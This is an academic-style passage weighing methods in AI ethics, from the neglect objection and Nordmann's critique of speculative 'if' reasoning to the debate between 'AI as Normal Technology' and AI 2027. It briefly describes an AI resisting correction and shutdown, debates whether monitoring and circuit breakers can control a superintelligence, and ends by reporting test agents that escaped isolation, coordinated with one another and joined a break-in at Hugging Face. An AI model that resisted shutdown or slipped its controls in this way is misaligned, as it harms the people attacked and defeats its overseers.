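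Swoboda and colleagues break the neglect objection into premises. Its supporters claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, lets AI companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. They claim that these effects distract people from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect is real, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Extra investment, for instance, could pay for work on both present and future harms. They also note that academics, politicians and members of civil society signed the Center for AI Safety's statement alongside the executives. Breaking the argument down this way is useful, although it mostly shows that the critics haven't proved their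 case. One of them also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so Swoboda and colleagues aren't all neutral either.

The best measurement comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias, which counts against the neglect objection as a claim about individuals. Respondents were also much more concerned about the immediate risks than about the existential ones.

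The result is strong evidence about how individuals react to headlines, but the neglect objection is mostly about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts them with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Survey respondents can worry about two things at once, but a funder can't give the same grant to two projects. Reading a few headlines is also different from being exposed to them for several years. Hoes herself told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

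Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that want the public to engage with AI governance, report that messages about extinction haven't produced sustained mobilisation, while messages about jobs, relationships and mental health do raise concern. If they are right, talk of extinction has probably not taken over the public's attention, and it may not have helped its advocates much.

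Researchers could look for displacement in institutions by comparing grants, hearings and new laws on algorithmic discrimination before and after 2023, when warnings of extinction became prominent. They would also have to estimate what would have happened without the warnings. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) give some examples of the warnings' influence on politicians. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction to the EU parliament almost word for word. In California, supporters of a bill before the legislature cited the danger of catastrophe to justify requiring safety tests for AI models and making large companies liable for harm. These cases show that politicians paid attention to extreme risks, but not that they dropped anything else as a result. The California bill might also have helped with present harms, since a company that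 has to test its models and pay for damage has a reason to be careful in general.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) finds a good deal of overlap between people who study present harms and people who study loss of control over AI. Both groups worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, and they support many of the same policies. They disagree about how far the two kinds of work compete for the same resources. A *Nature* editorial had urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies by asking why we shouldn't care about both, and about the connections between them.

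Both sides can be right about resources, because the total is fixed in some cases and not in others. A hospital board that meets for two hours a month has 24 hours a year. If it spends 12 of them on the distant future of radiology, it has only 12 left for the mammogram software it already uses. The field of AI ethics as a whole has no such limit, and alarm about the future might bring in money and people that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

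The objection about neglect of present harms, unlike the one about hype, applies to supposing that AI will transform society as much as to asserting it. Discussing what the hospital would do if software replaced radiologists takes as much of the board's time as predicting that it will. The board can address this by checking its current software first and then giving one meeting a year to radical change. For the field as a whole, the evidence so far doesn't support the claim that concern about the future has crowded out concern about the present, but most of it is about public opinion.

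### Determinism

Markelius and colleagues divide technological determinism into two beliefs, that technical progress can't be stopped and that society then adjusts to it. The first doesn't imply the second, since a government might be unable to keep AI out of its economy but still decide, through taxes and labour law, who gains from it.

The belief in unstoppable progress is particularly bad for ethics because it makes people overlook choices. Loi and colleagues complain that people start by treating artificial general intelligence as a possibility and end up treating it as a fixed constraint on every other policy, when they should treat it as one outcome among others that a society can promote or avoid. The AI company's board could easily make this mistake. If it assumes that AI will do most paid work within fifteen years, it will ask what the company owes to people who lose their wages,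 but not whether the company should build systems meant to replace them, even though that is the decision the company has most control over.

Loi and colleagues are less fair when they present MacAskill and Moorhouse as an example of determinism. They quote the pair's claim that business can go on as usual only if current trends stop. That claim is conditional, and the treaties and agreements that MacAskill and Moorhouse propose would be pointless if the outcome were settled.

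The other mistake is to infer what society will do from what a machine can do. Hinton made it in a prediction about radiologists that Markelius and colleagues quote. He expected deep learning to outperform radiologists soon, and concluded that people should stop training them. But even if the software had become as good as he expected, hospitals would still have had to decide to rely on it, regulators to allow it, and insurers to cover its mistakes.

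Bareis and colleagues looked for this kind of reasoning in academic work on existential risk from AI. In September 2024 they searched two databases of scholarly publications for terms such as "human extinction" and "rogue AI", and found 233 items. Removing duplicates and unsuitable papers left 81, and at least two of the three researchers read each one. They report that almost none discussed the material, economic or institutional conditions that AI depends on, such as chips, investment and politics. Most of the papers treated AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities keep growing, which Bareis and colleagues describe as a "technological determinist worldview". The philosopher David Thorstad was one of the few exceptions. He argued that growth in AI's abilities will run into limits on resources and the laws of physics.

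The review has limits. Bareis and colleagues interpreted the papers rather than counting how many made a determinist claim. They acknowledge that critical authors seem to publish in places the databases don't cover, and much of the influential writing on existential risk has also appeared in books and blogs. Their search terms select for papers about catastrophe, so the review provides little evidence about ethicists who expect radical change in work or medicine.

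A paper can also leave out chips and regulators without being determinist. A philosopher who asks whether people could control a machine far more intelligent than themselves can ignore the supply of chips, because she supposes that someone has already built the machine. The omission matters when an author asserts that something will happen. One paper in the review argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. An author who makes that claim has to explain why companies, governments and voters would all fail to prevent it.

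Swoboda and colleagues describe the two main arguments for existential risk in a way that partly answers the charge of determinism. In the first, people misuse AI. Researchers showed that they could use a drug-discovery system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. The danger depends on social conditions that the argument includes, namely who can get hold of such systems, how much the substances cost to make, and whether anyone wants to use them. In the second, an AI system develops goals that conflict with ours and resists correction, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off. The danger then comes mainly from the properties of the system, so that charge has more force. But people could still decide not to build the system or not to give it access to things that matter.

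People can also expect radical change without accepting technological determinism. They might predict rapid adoption because companies fear their competitors and governments fear each other. That prediction could be wrong, but it is about how people and institutions behave.

Supposing for the sake of argument that radical change will come doesn't make it inevitable, so only people who assert that it will come can be faulted for believing that progress can't be stopped. But people who merely suppose it can still make the mistake of inferring social effects from a machine's abilities alone. "If AI could do most paid work, most people would lose their wages" leaves out every employer, union and parliament that would have a say in the result, even though the "if" makes it look cautious. The AI company's board could include them by rewriting its premise as "If we and our rivals keep building systems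 to replace workers, if employers buy them, and if governments don't intervene, then most people may lose their wages." Because the first condition concerns the company's own actions, the board would have to discuss what the company should build.

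## Reasoning from "if" without predicting

The AI company's board could go further than adding conditions to its premise. It could stop forecasting and say only what would follow if AI could do most paid work. Ethicists who argued this way wouldn't need to presume that AI will transform society radically, because a conditional can be true even if its condition is never met. For example, "If software reads every scan, someone at the hospital must be able to overrule it" is a sound principle even for a hospital whose radiologists will always read the scans themselves.

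A company's board can't decide what to do this year from a conditional alone. Suppose the company would owe support to displaced workers if AI took over most paid work. To conclude that it should start a support fund now, the board needs another premise, such as that the change is likely enough to justify the cost, or that the fund would do good anyway. Alfred Nordmann objects that people who write about the ethics of future technologies tend to leave this premise out.

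### How an "if" becomes a demand

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) wrote about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, and the hope that it would free people from ageing or let machines read their thoughts. He objected to debates about technologies that would first need several scientific breakthroughs. He blamed opponents of these technologies as much as promoters, since both treated them as if they were coming. He did not object to ethicists studying glasses, Viagra or cosmetic surgery, which already exist and help people who still have human limits.

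His clearest example is about immortality, and we can set it out in three steps:

1. If researchers could stop people from ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was as bad as murder.
2. Researchers might one day find such a treatment.
3. Therefore anyone who questions the research now is complicit in murder.

Nordmann accepts the opening conditional as legitimate. But it concerns a world in which the treatment exists, while the conclusion is about people in a world where it doesn't and may never exist. Writers hide this gap by starting with "if" and later warning that we will be unprepared when the technology arrives. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional". He doesn't quote anyone who makes the whole argument. Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing, comes closest, since he saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing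 it by defeating ageing. Nordmann's example is therefore a bit of a caricature, but a support fund justified only by the possibility of mass unemployment would rest on the same mistake.

Extrapolation can also turn an "if" into a prediction. In 2002 paralysed patients could use brain implants to send a computer 2 bits of information a minute, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, they might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann objected that there was no trend to extend, because the patients were spelling words by concentrating and nobody had shown this to be an early stage of transmitting thoughts.

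Nordmann's targets included Nick Bostrom, who had written in 2006 that anyone who imagines the world of 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could well be false, and that we should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann replied that being unable to rule something out is not enough reason to take it seriously, and he called the prospect "incredible". He was right about the logic, but human-level AI now seems less far-fetched. Lazar notes that by 2025 even the AI sceptic Gary Marcus was putting it within two decades. Nordmann had made his own probability judgement when he decided which futures were too incredible to study, and at least in this case he seems to have been too confident.

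Nordmann contrasts this with global warming. When people hear that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if current trends continue, they ask whether the trends are real and how to stop them, rather than writing an ethics of underwater life. An ethicist who followed this example would examine the "if" before working out the "then", and would treat the "if" as something people might prevent.

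### Roache's reply and the later debate

In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that keeping speculative scenarios out of ethics would leave scientists without guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical projects. She thought ethicists should focus on whatever would most promote what is valuable, even if it isn't a current or likely problem. She added that cost-benefit analysis can favour preparing for a very unlikely outcome if the outcome is bad enough. For instance, a one in ten thousand chance of an accident that kills ten million people has an expected toll of a thousand deaths, so preventing it is worth a good deal of effort.

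Roache shows that an unlikely scenario can deserve attention, which is a good reply to anyone who wants to study only probable futures. But she doesn't show that we can ignore how likely the scenario is, because the calculation still uses the figure of one in ten thousand. If the true chance were one in ten billion, the expected toll would be a thousandth of a death, and ethicists would do more good by working on something else.

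Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, answered a similar claim by the editors of a book on nanoethics, who thought that raising irrelevant concerns would do less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip objected that time spent on one question can't be spent on others. Ethicists were debating the privacy of thoughts that no machine could read, while few were studying deep-brain stimulation, which helps patients with Parkinson's disease but can also alter moods and even personalities. Nordmann and Rip wanted more discussion of the quality of the promises people make about a technology. *From Nano to Quantum* describes their proposal as a "reality check" that should come before the ethical discussion. But Nordmann and Rip admit that it is hard to know which predictions are plausible enough to deserve reflection, so they need probabilities too.

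Nordmann replied to Roache in a later paper, *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*. Roache had counted thought experiments as a kind of speculative ethics. Nordmann has nothing against them, because a philosopher who runs one knows that its premise is contrary to fact. He objects when people use an imagined world to prepare for the effects of a technology. Firefighters who practise for a plane crashing into a nuclear power plant are preparing for an accident in the world they know, and something like it has happened before. But people in a world transformed by new technology will have grown used to the technology and changed their values. To prepare for that world, we would have to judge what is plausible in a world that is itself only more or less plausible. Nordmann calls this "plausibility squared" and thinks it is impossible. He adds that judging such a world by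 our own values would be paternalistic.

The charge of paternalism is too broad, since it would also apply to any parliament that sets up a pension scheme for people whose values will have changed by the time they retire. The worry about plausibility is more serious. Nordmann would instead treat an imagined society as a proposal and ask whether we would want it. The AI company's board could discuss whether a society without wage labour would be good. The answer would help the board decide what to build, but not how much to put into a support fund.

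Other philosophers would allow some speculation, with conditions. Armin Grunwald thinks it has a place if its authors make clear what kind of knowledge they are claiming, but he would class it as "explorative philosophy", not applied ethics. If he is right, boards shouldn't copy its conclusions directly into their rules. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, accepts Nordmann's criticisms of people who claim to know what may come, but thinks he defines anticipation too narrowly, because it can also mean exploring several futures or critically examining what a vision assumes. Urueña wants everyone involved to debate openly how plausible and desirable each future is. A hospital board could do this by inviting radiologists and patients to question a vendor's five-year forecast. The board would still have to judge how plausible the forecast is, but its judgement would be fairer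 and perhaps more accurate.

### Lazar's technological horizon

Ethicists had several methods for studying possible futures before Lazar wrote about AI. According to *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, most of the people who devised these methods accept that such work can become speculative when nobody knows how a technology will develop. To avoid this, Lazar proposes limiting how far ahead ethicists look. He defines the technological horizon as the boundary of the possible worlds we can reasonably understand from what we know now about AI and our social, political and economic structures.

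To stay within the horizon, the ethicist accepts two restrictions. She considers only plausible extensions of existing AI systems, because she could suppose almost anything about purely imaginary ones and would have nothing to adjust short of halting AI research. She also holds institutions roughly fixed, because otherwise she would have to invent a whole society as well as a machine. She then asks which features of the system would make good or bad outcomes more likely in that setting. Lazar calls these features opportunities and hazards. They don't determine what will happen, and she doesn't combine them into an overall prediction.

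Lazar's running example is the language model agent, an AI system that uses a language model to carry out complex tasks without direct human supervision. Progress on these agents might stall for years because they can perform a task in a demonstration but not reliably. They might soon be able to do nearly anything a competent person can do with a computer, or they might become far better than people at everything. Lazar thinks one could defend almost any distribution of probabilities over these futures. He prefers to ask how each would affect society.

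If AI agents become competent computer users, they will enter an economy dominated by large technology companies, many of which run platforms that already give them considerable power over users. An agent lets the person or company it acts for do much more. Lazar concludes that agents in this economy would tend to concentrate power further.

Suppose a patient asks her phone's agent to find a clinic and book a scan. If the company that made the phone also runs the agent, it can see her request, decide which clinics the agent considers, and charge clinics for a place on the list. If she leaves everything to the agent, she may never see the alternatives she could have compared by using several websites. The hazard comes from combining an agent that acts on its own with a company that profits from its choices. Regulators could require phone companies to let customers install agents made by others.

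The same reasoning also reveals an opportunity to weaken the platforms, since an independent agent could search every clinic's prices in seconds and move its user's business elsewhere. Lazar's method can be used to identify both effects, but not to predict which will be larger. A competition authority would want to know that before acting, but it can still choose a measure that helps whichever effect is larger, such as giving users the right to install an independent agent.

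The argument about agents doesn't depend on believing in radical change. Sayash Kapoor, who regards AI as a normal technology, co-wrote a position paper with Lazar against agents controlled by platforms. People with quite different forecasts can therefore agree on an if-then claim and on what to do about it, provided the "if" is close enough to the present.

### Three ways to study transformative AI

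Lazar defines transformative AI by both rapid, radical change in nearly every sector and unprecedented capabilities whose shape and effects are hard to anticipate in detail. This definition makes his own method harder to apply, because the ethicist can't hold institutions fixed for long if nearly every sector changes, and she can't easily list the features that matter if the capabilities are hard to anticipate. Lazar accepts that transformative AI is a harder subject than agents and describes three ways to approach it.

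The most cautious way to reason from "if" is to take a developer's own vision and criticise it from within. Some AI companies say they are trying to build superintelligence that is safe or "aligned". Lazar asks how a democratic public would control such a system. Even a perfectly safe system could end self-government if people left so many decisions to it that they no longer ran their collective lives and forgot how to. In his view, a company that hasn't thought about this is already putting democracy at risk, because a design that preserves self-government won't come about by accident.

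Criticism of this kind is close to the "vision assessment" that Nordmann recommends, in which people ask whether a promised technology is credible and would solve a problem they acknowledge. The critic needs to know only what the company is trying to do, but she can conclude only whether people should support the attempt. If the company succeeds anyway, she has no advice about what to do next.

A bolder approach is to list the assumptions in moral and political theory that transformative AI would make false. Lazar's examples are that all moral persons are roughly equal in their abilities, and that they are vulnerable to and dependent on each other. One person, one vote works partly because people can't multiply themselves. If software agents were moral persons, one could copy itself a thousand times the day before an election and merge the copies afterwards. The strong have reason to cooperate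 with the weak partly because they need them as workers and have cause to fear them as enemies. If a few people had machines that did all their work and defended them completely, this reason would disappear, and anyone who thought these people still owed something to others would need a different argument.

Lazar compares the result to a spec sheet for future philosophers, since it shows where existing theories will fail but doesn't provide new ones. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* argues similarly that speculative work in medicine can supply research questions and concepts that ethicists will need once a futuristic technology becomes imminent. This approach holds up fairly well against Nordmann's criticism, because the claim that copying would break "one person, one vote" is about voting and is true whether or not anyone ever builds an agent that deserves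 a vote.

The most ambitious approach is to build a moral or political theory for a world with transformative AI. Lazar thinks such a theory is more justified if it explains the transition from our society to the new one than if it only describes society ten years after the technology arrives. A theorist of work might argue that employers will replace staff with AI, wages will then fall, and governments will lose income tax. Governments will then depend for revenue on a few AI companies, which will be able to dictate policy. Others can check each step of this argument, and a government can try to block any of the steps, for example by taxing capital before wages fall.

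But this sequence has the problem of plausibility squared, which means that it becomes less likely with each uncertain step. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence has only about a 33% chance. The theorist also has little evidence for estimating the later steps, because they would happen in a society that the earlier ones had already changed. She can still use the sequence to learn where a government could intervene, but she shouldn't treat its last step as the likely result.

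### Will transformative AI arrive in a familiar world?

Lazar ends with two questions about whether transformative AI is within the horizon. Will it come from systems that resemble today's in the ways that matter? And will society still be much the same when it comes? He thinks that if both answers are yes, the ethics of transformative AI is feasible and urgent, and that if they are no, it is neither.

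Lazar answers yes to the question about systems. He thinks transformative AI would probably resemble existing AI at least as closely as DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025, resembles OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model from 2019. This example is less reassuring than he intends, because someone who had studied only GPT-2 would have had a hard time predicting what R1 could do, even though their architectures are similar. Lazar recalls that in mid-2022 many people thought true linguistic competence would require artificial general intelligence. Similar architecture is better evidence that today's means of control will still be useful, especially as he expects the current frontier companies to build the technology.

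Lazar also answers yes to the question about the world, because large social structures are fairly stable even in a turbulent year. That is reasonable if transformative AI arrives within ten years, since most countries will probably still have elections, courts, employers and income tax in 2036. If it arrives in 2075, we know much less about the institutions that will exist then. Even if it comes soon, his answer applies only to the world on the day it arrives. By definition, the technology would then start to change nearly every sector, so the ethicist would know much less about later conditions than about the starting ones.

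Both answers therefore depend partly on when transformative AI arrives. An ethicist could avoid forecasting the date by reasoning only about what would happen if the technology came before 2036. Her work would then be feasible, but it would be urgent only if the technology had a reasonable chance of arriving by then. Lazar's "non-trivial prospect" supplies that premise, and it is still a probability judgement, though a vague one.

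### Choosing which "if" to study

Ethicists can write any number of conditionals about what to do if AI does most paid work by 2040, stalls for thirty years, or becomes a moral person. No board can discuss them all, and the conditionals alone give it no basis for deciding where to start.

Suppose the hospital's board has one free meeting. It could decide who may overrule the software if software comes to read most scans. The board thinks this has a 30% chance of happening within ten years, and planning ahead would then save the hospital £1 million, so the meeting has an expected value of £300,000. Or the board could plan for software taking over nearly all treatment decisions. It gives this a 2% chance, but planning ahead would then save £10 million, so the expected value is £200,000. The board should therefore discuss scans. But if the chance of the larger change were 4%, planning for it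 would have an expected value of £400,000, and the board should discuss that. Its members could agree on every conditional and still disagree about the agenda, because they disagree about the chance of the larger change, which nobody can estimate to within two percentage points.

Lazar's method requires the same kind of judgement. He restricts ethicists to "plausible extensions" of today's systems and to capabilities those systems might "realistically" acquire, so someone has to decide what is likely enough to count. An ethicist who keeps her conclusions conditional and treats the outcome as something people can change avoids the mistake in the immortality argument, but she still relies on a forecast when she chooses her topic.

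Nordmann thinks we can recognise reasonable topics without judging how plausible a scenario is, for instance by checking whether it is used to justify research that someone is currently funding. By this test, ethicists in 2026 have good reason to study superintelligence and the replacement of human workers, since large companies are spending money to achieve both. The test is useful because anyone can check where money is going, but it lets investors set the agenda for ethics, which is what critics of hype were worried about. It would also exclude dangers that nobody pays to create, such as society's gradual loss of skills.

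If ethicists publish a hundred careful papers about AI replacing most workers and only two about it stalling, readers will probably conclude that replacement is likely, even though none of the authors predicted it. No single author can avoid this risk. Ethicists could reduce it by studying several futures, as Lazar does when he considers AI agents stalling as well as succeeding. They would then be less likely to suggest that one future is coming, and could see which recommendations the different futures have in common.

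So ethicists can give up the presumption, but they still have to judge probabilities. A rough estimate is often enough, because a board needs much less confidence to spend an afternoon on a scenario than to spend a tenth of its budget on it. The AI company's board could write its estimate next to each "if" on its agenda, along with the evidence that would make it drop the topic. Members who thought 10% was far too high a probability for the end of most paid work could then dispute it openly.

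## The view that AI is a normal technology

Anyone on the AI company's board who thinks a 10% chance that AI will end most paid work is far too high needs some account of what AI will do instead. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) offer the most developed one in *AI as Normal Technology*. They think people should treat AI like electricity, the internet and other general-purpose technologies, which almost every industry ends up using.

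Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as the Industrial Revolution led to the automation of most physical ones. But they expect this to take decades, with people staying in control of AI and finding plenty of other work to do. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species that will surpass its makers.

Critics have objected to the word "normal." *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* argues that the advanced AI Narayanan and Kapoor foresee would hardly be normal, because it would at least start a debate about whether machines are conscious and deserve legal rights. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) calls AI far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a technology can be normal without being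 mundane or predictable, since cars and social media also had effects that people didn't foresee. They admit that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title.

"AI as Normal Technology" makes three claims. It describes today's AI as a tool that people control, predicts that AI will remain one for the foreseeable future, and recommends that governments treat it as one, without drastic new policies. Someone could accept the description but reject the prediction. For example, a radiologist could agree that today's mammogram software is only a tool and still expect its successor to run her department by 2040.

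### Why they expect change to take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from the laboratory to society into stages. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates them with a company that creates a new language model (invention), a legal research tool that uses the model (innovation), and convincing many law firms to use the tool (diffusion). Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish one firm's decision to adopt a tool from the tool's spread through society. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so a sudden advance in AI models may not have sudden effects on society.

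Innovation is slow when mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned in a few hours to beat any human at chess by playing against itself, because nobody gets hurt when a program loses a game. Developers of self-driving cars also improved their systems by using them, but this took two decades because they couldn't put unsafe cars on thousands of roads to collect data. Narayanan and Kapoor call this problem the "capability-reliability gap". An agent that books hospital scans correctly 98% of the time would do very well in a demonstration, but at a hospital that books 500 scans a day, it would get about ten wrong. In a later paper, Narayanan, Kapoor and their coauthors ask developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026).

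Adoption is slow where a failure could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complex systems can fail in ways that testers miss. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. The tests therefore gave the tool a clue that wouldn't be available when a hospital needed a warning.

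Diffusion also requires people to reorganise their work. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power still hadn't shown up in the productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar with AI. By 2024 many people had tried it, but few used it for much of their working day.

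If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, wages won't collapse as soon as AI is *able* to do most paid work. They also expect people to move to new tasks as AI takes over old ones, and more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it.

### Objections from people who expect faster change

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and colleagues from the AI Futures Project reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group also produced AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far exceeds human abilities. Alexander and his colleagues think Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious adopters, when the boldest will set the pace. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy sepsis software, but its doctors can ask ChatGPT about a patient today without consulting anyone. Because a chatbot is so general, people can use it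 rather like an assistant, without installing a special system for each task.

The two sides disagree even about how much doctors use AI now. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The questions differ, so both figures could be right, and neither measures how often the chatbot changed a patient's treatment.

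A stronger objection is that a few adopters might matter much more than the rest. In AI 2027, the most important adopters are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company doesn't need a regulator's permission to use its latest model in its own research. If this produced much better models, the company could use them to help overcome the barriers elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a serious gap because a government that fears its army will fall behind a rival's may refuse to slow down the civilian companies its army depends on.

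Alexander also doubts that the speed limits are fixed. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so if self-driving cars needed twenty years, the likely reason is that AI learns less from each example than people do, and future systems may learn more. This is a good reply about driving, but it applies less well to knowledge that comes only from slow experiments on people. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, even a researcher who learns quickly from the results has to wait five years for them.

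The deepest disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. Alexander's group expects this process to begin within two to ten years and to make most of the supposed limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI system can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. But they acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

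Narayanan and Kapoor believe people can control AI without first solving alignment. They would audit and monitor it, give it access only to what it needs, and install the equivalent of circuit breakers. Alexander and his colleagues agree that these measures help with early systems, but they compare using them against a hostile superintelligence to using a secure website to protect yourself from the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service.

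Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the risk to be zero. Alexander's group compares this to dismissing COVID-19 in early March 2020 because nobody had yet proved that it would spread as well abroad as it had in Wuhan. The comparison is a bit unfair, since epidemiologists had many earlier pandemics to learn from. But Alexander's group is right that being able to learn more about a risk is a reason to study it, not to plan as if it were zero.

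In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens (2026) thinks the essay is still popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may well explain its popularity, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong. In a discussion of the post on the forum LessWrong, oliviahelens granted that much of it overlaps with Alexander's reply, with another year of evidence added.

### What the two camps agree on

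Many readers have looked for a position halfway between AI 2027 and AI as normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is surprisingly hard, because the two camps have different accounts of how technology affects society, and anyone who mixes them may contradict herself. For instance, someone who expects a superintelligence in 2030 that could outwit any government, but also expects hospitals to spend thirty years working out how to use it, would have to explain why it couldn't help them. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

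However, a board can assign probabilities to the two accounts instead of mixing them. It might think there is a 70% chance that Narayanan and Kapoor are right and a 30% chance that *AI 2027* is. This middle position is consistent, and most people who are unsure should probably take it.

The camps agree on much about the near future. At a workshop in July 2025, several of them looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and found none. This led to a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include three people who wrote AI 2027. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. They also agree that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the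 next decade, the world would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.

Narayanan, Kapoor and the three AI 2027 forecasters think AI could match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) by 2027 or 2028. None of them would be very surprised, though, if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They expect the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs. Their forecasts differ after that. The AI 2027 forecasters gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

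This is a problem for a board that hopes to wait and see who is right. If both camps expect roughly the same things until 2029, high benchmark scores and clumsy agents are consistent with both views. Only evidence that surprises one camp more than the other would help the board decide between them.

### The evidence from 2026

AI models are mastering the benchmarks at least as fast as the joint statement suggested. One example in the statement was ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that used features designed by OpenAI. When the benchmark came out in March, the best model had scored about 0.5%.

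Narayanan and Kapoor argued that benchmarks are a poor guide to usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but lawyers spend little of their time answering exam questions. In 2026 OpenAI supplied further evidence. The Decoder reports that the company's audit of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, found that many of the tests rejected correct solutions and that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

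The length of the tasks that AI can complete may be better evidence. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's estimates rise from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which came out in 2023, to at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. But METR (2026) warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks can't give reliable estimates above 16 hours. A model that fails half the time also has not closed the capability-reliability gap, and no hospital would let it handle a day's bookings.

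In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) examined the claim in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* and pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long. Google had not published the code or logs, or reported whether the agents copied existing code. Even so, the researchers accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. In the joint statement six months earlier, both camps had expected that AI wouldn't be able to operate autonomously for long periods before strong AGI, a forecast that now looks too cautious.

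Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The part about persuasion now looks less likely to hold. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's broader idea that trained people are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve. It doesn't refute the prediction itself, because they had said beforehand that small donations are a weak test, since people often give to charity voluntarily.

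There has also been some progress toward recursive self-improvement. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. We should treat the figure with caution, because people still supervised the work and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. But if the trend continues, it should make Narayanan and Kapoor less confident.

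The most disturbing evidence comes from agents that did things nobody had authorised. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

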